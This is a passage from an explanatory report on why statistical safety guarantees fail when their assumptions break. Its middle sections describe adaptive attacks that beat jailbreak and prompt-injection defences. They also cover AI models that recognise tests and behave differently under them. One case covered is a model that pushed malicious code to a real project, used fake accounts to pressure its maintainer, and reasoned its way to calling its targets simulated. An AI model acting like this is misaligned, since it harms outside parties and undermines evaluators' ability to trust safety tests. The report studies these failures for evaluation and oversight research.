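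The company could compensate by calibrating more strictly, but only if η is below δ/H, which is 0.5 points here. It would also need a proven upper limit on η, and testing attacks only gives a lower limit. In Ray's experiment, inserting one short passage, fixed in advance, raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 points. The experiment used a single threshold, so it doesn't rule out a robust calibration, but keeping η below half a point looks very hard.

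### Defences that held only against known attacks

Developers of language models defend them against *jailbreaks*, requests designed to get harmful answers, and *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in material that the model reads. They often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

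The attackers included automated searches and more than 500 people in a public competition. When people were compared with a fixed list of attacks, they succeeded in every scenario, while the list succeeded in none. Later, in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, announced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems, according to its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*.

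Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop casual misuse. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences. Still, the results undermine most of the original claims. The low failure rates were correct averages over old attacks, but no determined attacker would keep to those attacks.

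If a strong attacker fails during adaptive testing, the developer learns only that this attacker's methods did not work within the time and budget allowed. Hoeffding's inequality can bound a system's failure rate when the test cases are random, but no formula does this for the system's failure rate against the next attacker.

### Adapting to a test set without meaning to

Developers can invalidate their own test by using its results to improve the system. Suppose a team wants to predict whether a patient's average blood sugar tomorrow will be above or below its usual level, but the outcome is random, with even odds. The team writes 500 rules that guess at random and scores each on the same 2,000 test days. It then reverses the predictions of every rule that was right less than half the time and takes the majority vote of all 500. The vote is right about 65% of the time on the test days but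 only 50% on new days.

The usual correction for multiple tests, which divides the failure allowance among them, would not have prevented this. Counting reversals, the team had 1,000 rules to choose from, and splitting a δ of 0.05 among them gives a Hoeffding margin of 5 points. That margin is wide enough if the team releases the best single rule, which would score between 53% and 54% on the test days. But the team built the vote from the test results, so the correction would have to cover all 2⁵⁰⁰ votes that those results could have produced.

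A simple remedy is to reveal less about each result. If the team learns only that a candidate failed, and stops at the first pass, the test records can influence the next candidate only through that failure. The guarantee then holds if the team splits δ among a preset number of attempts. For the insulin company's original test, allowing 20 attempts raises the margin from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. A candidate can then have at most 22 harmful days in 2,000 instead of 45, so the policy with 40 would no longer pass.

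A team that needs actual scores can use the *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. Someone outside the team keeps the test records and answers the team's queries about them.

1. The holder compares the candidate's score on the training data with its score on the test records.
2. If the two are close, the holder reports the training score, which the team already has. The team learns only that the scores roughly agree.
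3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the holder reports the test score with some random noise added, and deducts the answer from a fixed budget. The threshold is also slightly random, so that the team can't use it to work out the exact score.
4. When the budget runs out, the company must collect new test records.

In the coin-toss example, most of the 500 rules would score close to 50% on both sets, so the team would learn very little about which ones happened to suit the test days. However, the method gives a less precise answer, and somebody has to enforce the budget. It also fails if the team can obtain the raw records or keep an unrecorded copy of the test.

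### Systems that can recognise a test

Suppose the insulin company buys its dosing software from a supplier. The software gives smaller doses whenever staff upload readings every hour, which happens only in supervised trials. The harm rate is 2% in the trial and 8% at home. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a learning program can pick up the pattern if cautious doses earned more reward under supervision. More trial days would not help, because the software's behaviour in the trial is not a sample of its behaviour at home.

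The size of the error depends on how often the system recognises the test. Let m be the harm rate measured in the test and r the share of test cases that the system recognises. If it causes no harm in those cases, its harm rate in the others is

m / (1 − r).

If the measured rate is 1%, the rate in unrecognised cases is 1.25% when the recognition rate r is 20%, 10% when r is 90%, and 100% when r is 99%. Recognition therefore has a limited effect on the measurement when it is occasional, but makes a good result almost worthless when it is near-perfect.

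For language models, researchers usually estimate r from the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test rose from 1–2% in one Claude model to 20.6% in experimental models. If models mentioned every test they recognized, the true rate would be at most 1.26 times the measured rate, even at the higher figure. But a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The forum post *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* describes about 32,000 runs with six models, in which the wording of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than what the models wrote about being tested. This is one person's experiment, but it suggests that reasoning text is a poor measure of r.

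There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

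It is less clear how well models can tell tests from real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic as showing that leading models can already do so very reliably. But Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, produced simulated test runs that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Both findings can hold if this ability depends on how realistic the test is, in which case any value of r applies only to one model on one test.

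### The Mythos 5 incident

An incident in July 2026 shows that a model can also behave badly while describing its surroundings as a test. UK AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with a simulated target but access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, while referring to the people it targeted as simulated. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

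In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how often they would attack an outside party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and how often its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
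|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

These figures could be off in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in real use if it realizes its behavior is being tested, but it may behave worse if it realizes its surroundings are simulated, since attacking a simulated person harms nobody.

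The first kind makes the low figures for Anthropic's newer models hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked. The newer Anthropic models mentioned this possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or recognition of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both may have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

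The second kind matters most for GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) accept that the model may have carried out some of its attacks because it was aware of the simulation, so the 32% attack rate could overstate the rate in real use. They remain concerned, partly because the attacks were outside the assigned task even in a simulation. The model also kept attacking, though less often, when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

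A further experiment makes it harder to excuse Mythos 5's attack on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point in the original run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

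Mythos 5's statements that its targets were simulated also rested on poor evidence, such as a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model argues towards the conclusion that lets it continue the task. If they are right, such statements are partly a justification for the attack and not its cause, so evaluators shouldn't dismiss an attack because the model called its target simulated. The experiment also found that most of the other models' actions didn't match their answers, so a safety test made up of questions would have missed much of this behaviour.

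Järviniemi and colleagues believe their main findings about Mythos 5 hold despite these complications. That seems right, since the model rarely mentioned an alignment test and had already attacked real people. A near-zero rate is much weaker evidence when a model often mentions being tested. UK AISI had tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none, but in April 2026 UK AISI warned that growing awareness of tests was one reason to interpret the results carefully.

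Training a model not to mention tests would lower the measured value of r, but the model might still recognise them. Hobbhahn sees no clear solution that avoids this risk. The lower value would look more reassuring, but evaluators would have less evidence about how far to trust it.

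## Which assumptions can be checked, and how

A company can look for evidence on each assumption behind its safety test, but some evidence is much harder to get. It already has the old policy's logs. Deployment inputs, such as patients' ages and glucose readings, arrive as soon as clinics start using the new policy. Outcomes take longer, and some require extra measurements. The table sorts the assumptions by the most easily obtained data that can reveal a violation.

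| Data needed | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Coverage | The company can list the doses its candidate would give and look for them in the log. |
| Logs | Correct action probabilities (in part) | Large errors usually change the average weight, though some leave it at 1. |
| Logs | Independent records (in part) | Repeated patients, clinics and dates reveal obvious links between records. |
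| Logs | Untouched held-out data | A register of every use of the test records would show whether anyone reused them. |
| Unlabelled deployment inputs | Same population | Clinics record patients' traits before any outcome occurs. |
| Fresh outcomes | Stable environment | Patients can look the same as before and respond differently. |
| Fresh outcomes | Correctly recorded outcomes | Measuring a random sample again, with a trusted instrument, exposes recording errors. |
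| None | No hidden confounder | Confounded and unconfounded decisions can produce identical records. |
| None | A known range for an open-ended score | A sample can miss a rare loss of any size. |
| None | The right definition of harm | Records don't show what people care about. |
| None | No adversary | Someone who has not acted yet leaves no trace. |

### Why a passed check proves little

Suppose the company wants to check whether the harm rate is still 2% after the release. (The figures are again invented.) It collects outcomes for 100 new patient-days and will conclude that the rate has risen if at least 6 are harmful. If the true rate is still 2%, the chance of a false alarm is less than 2%.

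If the true rate has tripled to 6%, which is above the harm ceiling, the probability of at least 6 harmful days is only 56%. This probability is the test's *power*, and the check misses the change the other 44% of the time. With 200 days and a cutoff of 8, the power rises to 92%. Detecting smaller changes takes far more data, which is why the monitor in *Available Guardrails* so rarely detected a 2.5% shift.

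If 3 of the 100 days are harmful, the result is compatible with an unchanged rate of 2%. But it is also compatible with a rate well above the ceiling, because the exact 95% upper bound is 7.6%. The company should count the check as evidence of safety only if the upper bound is below 5%, as in the original safety test.

### Averages without a known limit

For some assumptions, no amount of data gives a test any power. Harm scored as yes or no has a known range by definition, but the company might want to limit the average cost of treating low blood sugar, and that cost has no fixed maximum. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for an average exists without some restriction on the distribution.

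1. Take any distribution of costs and any method that computes a 95% upper bound on the average from 2,000 records.
2. Add a catastrophe that occurs in one record in a million, and make it so expensive that the true average rises to some huge figure M.
3. A sample of 2,000 records contains no catastrophe 99.8% of the time, so the method nearly always receives the same kind of data as before.
4. With the catastrophe included, a valid bound must be at least M in 95% of samples. Without it, the bound must therefore still be at least M in about 94.8% of samples.
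5. M can be any number, so the bound must be infinite in about 94.8% of samples, even if the real costs are all small.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also restricts this kind of inference to bounded outcomes. The company could cap each cost at, say, $10,000, but its guarantee would then cover only the capped cost.

### Testing whether outcomes have changed

In a stable environment, patients with the same recorded facts have the same risk before and after the release. Statisticians call this *conditional independence* of the outcome and the period, given the recorded facts. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that conditional independence can't be tested when the recorded facts are continuous quantities, such as a glucose level. Any test that wrongly rejects conditional independence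 at most 5% of the time also rejects it at most 5% of the time when it is false. This holds for any sample size, even if every quantity has a known range.

To see why, suppose harm has become more common at every glucose level, so conditional independence fails. The same data could have arisen if the distant decimal places of each reading encoded both the period and the outcome. The full reading would then reveal the outcome, so the period would add no information and conditional independence would hold. The code changes each reading by less than a billionth, and it could start beyond however many decimal places a test uses. A test that rarely rejects conditional independence when the code is present must therefore rarely reject it when the code is absent.

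Such a code is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption, such as that risk changes smoothly with glucose. An analyst can instead sort patients into a few glucose bands and compare outcomes before and after the release within each band. Shah and Peters confirm that the impossibility result does not apply to discrete values like these. The comparison can still mislead if the mix of patients within a band has changed. For continuous data, Shah and Peters offer a test that predicts each of the two quantities from the recorded facts and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the predictions are accurate enough, which an analyst can judge more easily than conditional independence itself.

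### Two worlds with the same records

With hidden confounding, the two explanations are both plausible and fit the data equally well. In the earlier example, doctors saw which patients were frail and mostly gave them the lower dose. The table compares this with a world where doctors chose doses at random and frailty made no difference.

| | Doctors responded to frailty | Doctors chose at random |
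|---|---|---|
| Share of days with the high dose | 50% | 50% |
| Harm on those days | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Harm the high dose would have caused on the other days | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Harm if every patient gets the high dose | 8% | 3.2% |

Outcomes on low-dose days can match as well, so every possible log has the same probability in both worlds. Any test computed from the log therefore has the same probability of each result in both worlds, although the candidate is safe in one and unsafe in the other. The worlds differ in what the high dose would have done to patients who didn't receive it. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the data never contain those outcomes, so the assumption can't be tested without further assumptions.

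A randomised trial can supply the missing evidence, and *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) describes a test that compares trial data with ordinary records. If giving the high dose at random leads to harm on 8% of days, but the log implies 3.2%, the log is probably confounded. This conclusion holds only if the dose has the same effect in both groups of patients. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) instead compares data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Under certain conditions, this comparison can refute the assumption that there is no hidden confounder, but it can't confirm it.

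### Checking inputs without outcomes

Monitoring inputs is attractive because they are easy to collect and available early. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) measure the share of familiar images that a classifier labels with confidence. Their monitor raises an alarm when that share is unusually low among recent images. It generally detected shifts better than earlier methods did, on shifts ranging from simple noise to deliberately misleading images.

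*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. The monitor briefly retrains part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions on new cases while staying correct on a few old cases with known outcomes. This is easier when the new cases are unfamiliar, so an unusually low error on the old cases triggers an alarm. The monitor matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. The proof that it detects shifts covers only extreme ones, and the proof's main condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it.

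A monitor without outcome data from deployment cannot detect a pure conditional shift. As *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains, if the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from them, even if the outcomes change.

### Learning that refuses when it cannot certify

Unlabelled inputs can support a real guarantee if one assumes that the outcomes for a given input haven't changed. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, designed algorithms that receive labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, then either return a classifier or refuse. The algorithms have two properties:

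- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm does not return a classifier whose error rate in deployment is above ε.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm returns a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

A small example shows how this is possible without outcomes from deployment. Suppose a day is dangerous exactly when the patient exercises for longer than some unknown limit, and the training data show that the limit is between 40 and 42 minutes. An alarm set at 41 minutes can then be wrong only on days with 40 to 42 minutes of exercise. The company measures what share of the deployment inputs are such days. If the share is 1%, the alarm's error rate is at most about 1%, however different the new patients are in other ways. If the share is 12%, the algorithm refuses.

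With many inputs, a more general method compares *moments*, which are averages of the inputs, their squares, their products and so on. The algorithm returns no classifier if any of these differ noticeably between training and deployment. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If two polynomials are close on the training inputs and the moments match, they are also close on the deployment inputs. The proof uses this to show that low training error carries over to deployment, for any rule that fits tightly between two such polynomials.

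Klivans and colleagues make no assumption about the deployment inputs, but they do need the following:

- The true rule belongs to a known class, such as thresholds on a weighted sum of the inputs.
- The same rule applies in deployment.
- The training inputs follow a known type of distribution, such as a Gaussian.

If no rule in the class fits both data sets perfectly, the guaranteed error grows to a multiple of λ, plus ε. λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the class can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of this size. The company can't calculate λ, because it depends on outcomes in deployment. For example, if a new insulin formulation lowers the exercise limit from 41 minutes to 30, the inputs look the same, so the algorithm still returns the alarm, which then misses every dangerous day with 30 to 41 minutes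 of exercise.

The algorithms can also be slow. For some classes of rules, such as convex regions, their running time must grow exponentially with the number of input variables, d, while ordinary learning takes time exponential only in about the square root of d. The algorithms may also return no rule after a harmless shift, since completeness guarantees a rule only when the training and deployment distributions are identical. Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an algorithm that tolerates some shift, returning a rule or not depending on the share of deployment inputs that a filter rejects.

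This improves on assuming that the population stays the same, because the algorithm checks the information it requires about the inputs. But it still relies on the assumption that the outcomes for a given input are stable.

### Betting against the guarantee

Once outcomes arrive, the company can monitor harm directly. Repeating an ordinary test every day is a mistake, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. A *test martingale* avoids this buildup of false alarms by treating the monitor as a gambler who bets that the guarantee is false.

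The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every patient-day. A harmful day multiplies the money by 1.6, and a safe day multiplies it by about 0.968. If the harm rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 ≈ 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. At lower harm rates, the gambler loses on average. If the harm rate never exceeds the 5% ceiling, Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits the probability that the money ever reaches c dollars to 1/c. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of sounding, however long the monitoring lasts.

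If the harm rate is 8% from the first day, the alarm sounds after about 400 patient-days on average, about 32 of them harmful. At a harm rate of 6%, this gambler usually loses money and may never raise an alarm. The best bet for a 6% rate uses smaller stakes and takes about 3,100 patient-days to raise an alarm, about 186 of them harmful. The company doesn't know the new rate in advance, so a practical monitor splits the money among several bets, which makes the alarm somewhat slower.

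Late reporting can do more harm than a slow statistical test. With 2,000 patients, 400 patient-days pass in about five hours. If clinics report outcomes once a week, 14,000 patient-days pass before the first report. At a rate of 8%, about 1,120 of those are harmful, so faster reporting would protect more patients here than a better test would.

### Tracking risk and diagnosing the change

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a monitor that ignores harmless changes. It computes an upper bound on the model's average loss in the original data and a lower bound on its average loss in deployment. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the company can check it after every case. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The company can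 instead set the alarm to go off when the lower bound exceeds a fixed ceiling. The method needs a loss with a known range. It also needs true outcomes for at least some cases, although these may arrive late.

One experiment tested a classifier of handwritten digits on distorted images. Shifting the digits' position was the only distortion that consistently caused a harmful drop in accuracy, although it looks the mildest to a person. A monitor that reacts to any visible change would have flagged the wrong images.

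When conditions drift, the method tracks the average risk since the start, so a long safe period can hide a new problem. If the harm rate is 2% for 1,000 patient-days and then jumps to 8%, the average takes another 1,000 patient-days to reach 5%, and 80 of those are harmful. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. This detects recent changes sooner, but false alarms will eventually occur, so the company controls the average time between them instead of the chance of ever having one.

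*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with importance weights. Its main monitor bets on how unusual each new prediction error is compared with earlier ones, and a second monitor tracks only the inputs. If the second monitor detects a shift, the main one reweights the old cases to match the new mix of inputs. When this correction works, the main monitor raises no alarm. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests a conditional shift, while signals from both suggest that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work.

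On three datasets, WATCH detected conditional shifts after an average of about 115 to 190 cases, while the corresponding method from Podkopaev and Ramdas took 475 to 813. Both methods had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. When both used restarts, WATCH took 102 to 157 cases and the other method took 111 to 193. Betting without importance weights was just as fast, so the weights mainly help avoid unnecessary alarms.

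The WATCH paper also shows how easily an assumption can go unnoticed. In its first four versions, the main theorem omitted the condition that a new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. The corrected version includes a counterexample with just three observations. Prinster and colleagues report that the omission does not affect their experiments.

A betting monitor can also miss a complete change in the data if the scores it bets on keep the same distribution. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) replaced images of handwritten digits with images of letters chosen to have matching scores, and the monitor could not detect the switch. This is a good reason to bet on harm itself when outcomes are available, since a change that preserves the distribution of harm also preserves the harm rate.

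### Auditing fresh cases

A fresh audit takes a random sample of cases from current use and determines their true outcomes. Because the new policy produced these cases, the audit needs no importance weights, and it doesn't matter whether the old data were confounded or came from different patients.

The smallest useful audit is one with no harmful cases. If the true harm rate is α, the probability of n clean cases in a row is (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

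n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 0.05, a ceiling of 5% requires 59 clean cases, and a ceiling of 0.1% requires 2,995. If one case is harmful, the 5% ceiling requires 93 cases in total. A company should usually plan a larger audit that allows for some harm, because a policy with a true rate of 2%, well under the 5% ceiling, has only a 30% chance of producing 59 clean cases.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this idea to power grids. Operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Fully simulating every possible outage is slow, so operators often use a quick formula to decide which ones they can skip. The formula can fail when a new control system runs the grid under unfamiliar conditions.

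For each operating decision, Manoharan's method fully simulates a random sample of the possible outages. It then selects the outages that the formula rates as safest as candidates for skipping, and computes an exact upper bound on the share of these candidates that would cause an overload. It adds candidates step by step and stops at the first step where the bound exceeds the limit. The operator simulates all the remaining outages. If the formula is poor, the method skips fewer outages, but the guarantee still holds.

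The table shows results for a large test grid after a change of control system, with a limit of 15%.

| Method | Skipped outages that would cause an overload | Outages simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Quick formula alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Threshold set on historical data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Fresh audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The threshold based on historical data did worst, although its guarantee would have held without the shift. The audit stayed well within the limit but required nearly half of the simulations. A stricter limit requires more simulations. At 1%, the method had to simulate every outage on two of the three grids tested, because a single operating decision involved too few outages to provide a large enough sample.

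Manoharan assumes that the sample is random and that the full simulation gives the right answer. The method limits the share of skipped outages that are dangerous, but any particular one could still be dangerous. Auditing is safer for a grid than for insulin dosing because an operator can simulate an outage before it happens and find a dangerous one without harming anyone, while an insulin audit detects harm only after a patient has suffered it.

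Choosing the audited days afterwards, from ordinary use, also makes it harder for software to behave better during the audit, since nothing marks those days in advance. But the random draw covers only days that have already happened. If the company audits in March and patients start responding differently in April, the result remains correct for March, but applying it to April would again require assuming a stable environment, which no longer holds.

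Repeating the audit shortens the period over which the company must make this assumption. Twelve monthly audits that share a failure allowance of 0.05 need 107 clean cases each, or 1,284 a year, to support a 5% ceiling for every month. Even then, a change on the day after an audit can go unnoticed for a month unless the company also monitors outcomes as they arrive.

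## What the guarantee is worth when an assumption may be false

After every available check, the insulin company will still have some doubt about its assumptions, and it can't settle a few of them, such as the absence of a hidden confounder, with any data. The clinic still has to decide whether to install the policy. It would like to know how likely the safety test was to pass an unsafe policy, but δ bounds that probability only if the assumptions are true.

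### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) studies this gap for catastrophes that scientists consider very improbable, such as a disaster caused by a particle accelerator. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the scientists' argument is sound.

1. A risk analysis gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. It can't fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.
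2. The decision depends on P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.
3. By the rules of probability, P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).
4. Experts make mistakes, so P(not A) is above zero, and an unsound argument usually can't rule out the catastrophe.
5. If P(X | A) is tiny, the second term can therefore be much larger than the first.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The total risk is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. If better calculations lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

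One of their real cases is an analysis of whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, could convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. It put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The safety case did have a gap, because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed a universe in which their own planet had not survived. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this.

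### Applying the formula to the failure allowance

For the insulin policy, let X be the event that the test passes an unsafe candidate, and A the statement that all the assumptions hold. If A is true, the probability of X is at most δ. Suppose the company sees a 10% chance that some assumption is false and, as the worst case, supposes that an unsafe candidate would then always pass. (All figures in the insulin example are invented.) The total is at most

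0.05 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 14.5%.

Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers the total only to 10.1%, and the company would need about 4,600 patients instead of 2,000 to keep the Hoeffding margin at 2.7 points. Halving the doubt about the assumptions to 5%, with δ still at 0.05, lowers the total slightly more, to 9.75%.

### Combining an error rate with a degree of belief

In this sum, the 5% is a frequency over imagined repetitions of the test, while the 10% is somebody's degree of belief about a single case. Adding them is reasonable before the test is run, because someone who accepts that the procedure errs at most 5% of the time, and knows nothing special about the next run, has good reason to believe that the probability of an error in that run is at most 5%. Both numbers are then degrees of belief. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) treat all the probabilities in a safety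 assessment this way, including doubt about assumptions.

After the test, the data can make the original error rate irrelevant. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) gives a simple example. Someone draws two numbers, each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, where θ is an unknown whole number. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger contains θ in 7 out of 9 cases, or 78%. But if the draws are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, so the interval certainly contains it. If both draws are 3, the interval is just the number 3, which equals θ in only a third of such cases.

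Pawitan and colleagues consider a confidence level a fair betting price for one observed interval when no feature of the data, like the gap between the draws here, reveals a consistently better price. They prove that, under certain conditions, no feature does so if the confidence calculation uses all the information in the data. The theorem covers continuous measurements, so it does not directly justify treating the confidence level of a Hoeffding bound on a count of harmful days as a fair betting price.

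Suppose half of all candidate insulin policies are unsafe, a safe one passes a valid test half the time, and a test with a false assumption passes every candidate. With the 10% chance that an assumption is false, 21% of the policies that pass are unsafe, compared with 9% if the assumptions were certain. A pass also raises the probability that an assumption is false from 10% to 29%, because an invalid test passes more candidates than a valid one. The 14.5%, like δ, is therefore not the chance that a released policy is unsafe.

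### Objections to the argument

Every scientific claim is conditional, so critics could object that the argument singles out safety guarantees unfairly. Ord and colleagues accept that it applies to all risk estimates, but point out that it rarely matters. An extra thousandth of a percentage point barely changes an estimate of 10%, but doubles an estimate of 0.001%. Similarly, if δ is 5% and the doubt about the assumptions were only 0.1%, the total would rise to 5.1%, and the clinic could ignore the difference. With a doubt of 10%, most of the total comes from the assumptions.

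A clinic should weigh its doubts about the new policy against its doubts about the fallback policy, which also depends on assumptions, for instance that patients still respond to the old doses as they used to. Doubt about the new policy is a reason to reject it only if the doubt about the old one is smaller or less serious. Ord and colleagues make a similar comparison in response to the objection that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will cause a disaster. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel.

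It is harder to answer the complaint that nobody can estimate P(not A). Ord and colleagues offer some rough guides:

- One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Since many flawed papers are never retracted, this is a lower limit on serious flaws.
- In hospitals, where staff have every reason to calculate correctly, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error.
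- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

These figures concern mistakes in research and arithmetic. An assumption such as "the patients will stay the same" can fail without anyone making a mistake, so the doubt about a safety test should usually be larger than these figures. Mathematical errors, such as the missing condition in the WATCH theorem, add to that doubt.

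Experts can also disagree widely. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to judge the probability that a safety system would fail. Three gave a very high figure. The other nine were about 90% confident that the probability was below 1 in 100, but the average implied by their beliefs was still about 1 in 100, because the remaining 10% included much higher values. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives a starker example from NASA, where managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle while engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price argues that decision-makers must still use such rough judgements when they can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice.

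The company can make the task easier by calculating how much doubt it can tolerate. If the clinic accepts a total of 10% and δ is 0.05, the probability of a false assumption must be below 5.3% in the worst case. People who can't defend an exact figure may still agree on whether it is above or below 5%. Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

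Another objection to the worst case in the insulin calculation is that a false assumption need not cause harm. The corrected analysis of the American collider, for example, lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion per year. A hidden confounder can also make a safe policy look dangerous. If an unsafe candidate passes only 30% of the time when an assumption is false, its overall chance of passing is 7.5% with δ at 0.05 and 3.1% with δ at 0.001, so a stricter test is much more useful than the worst case suggested.

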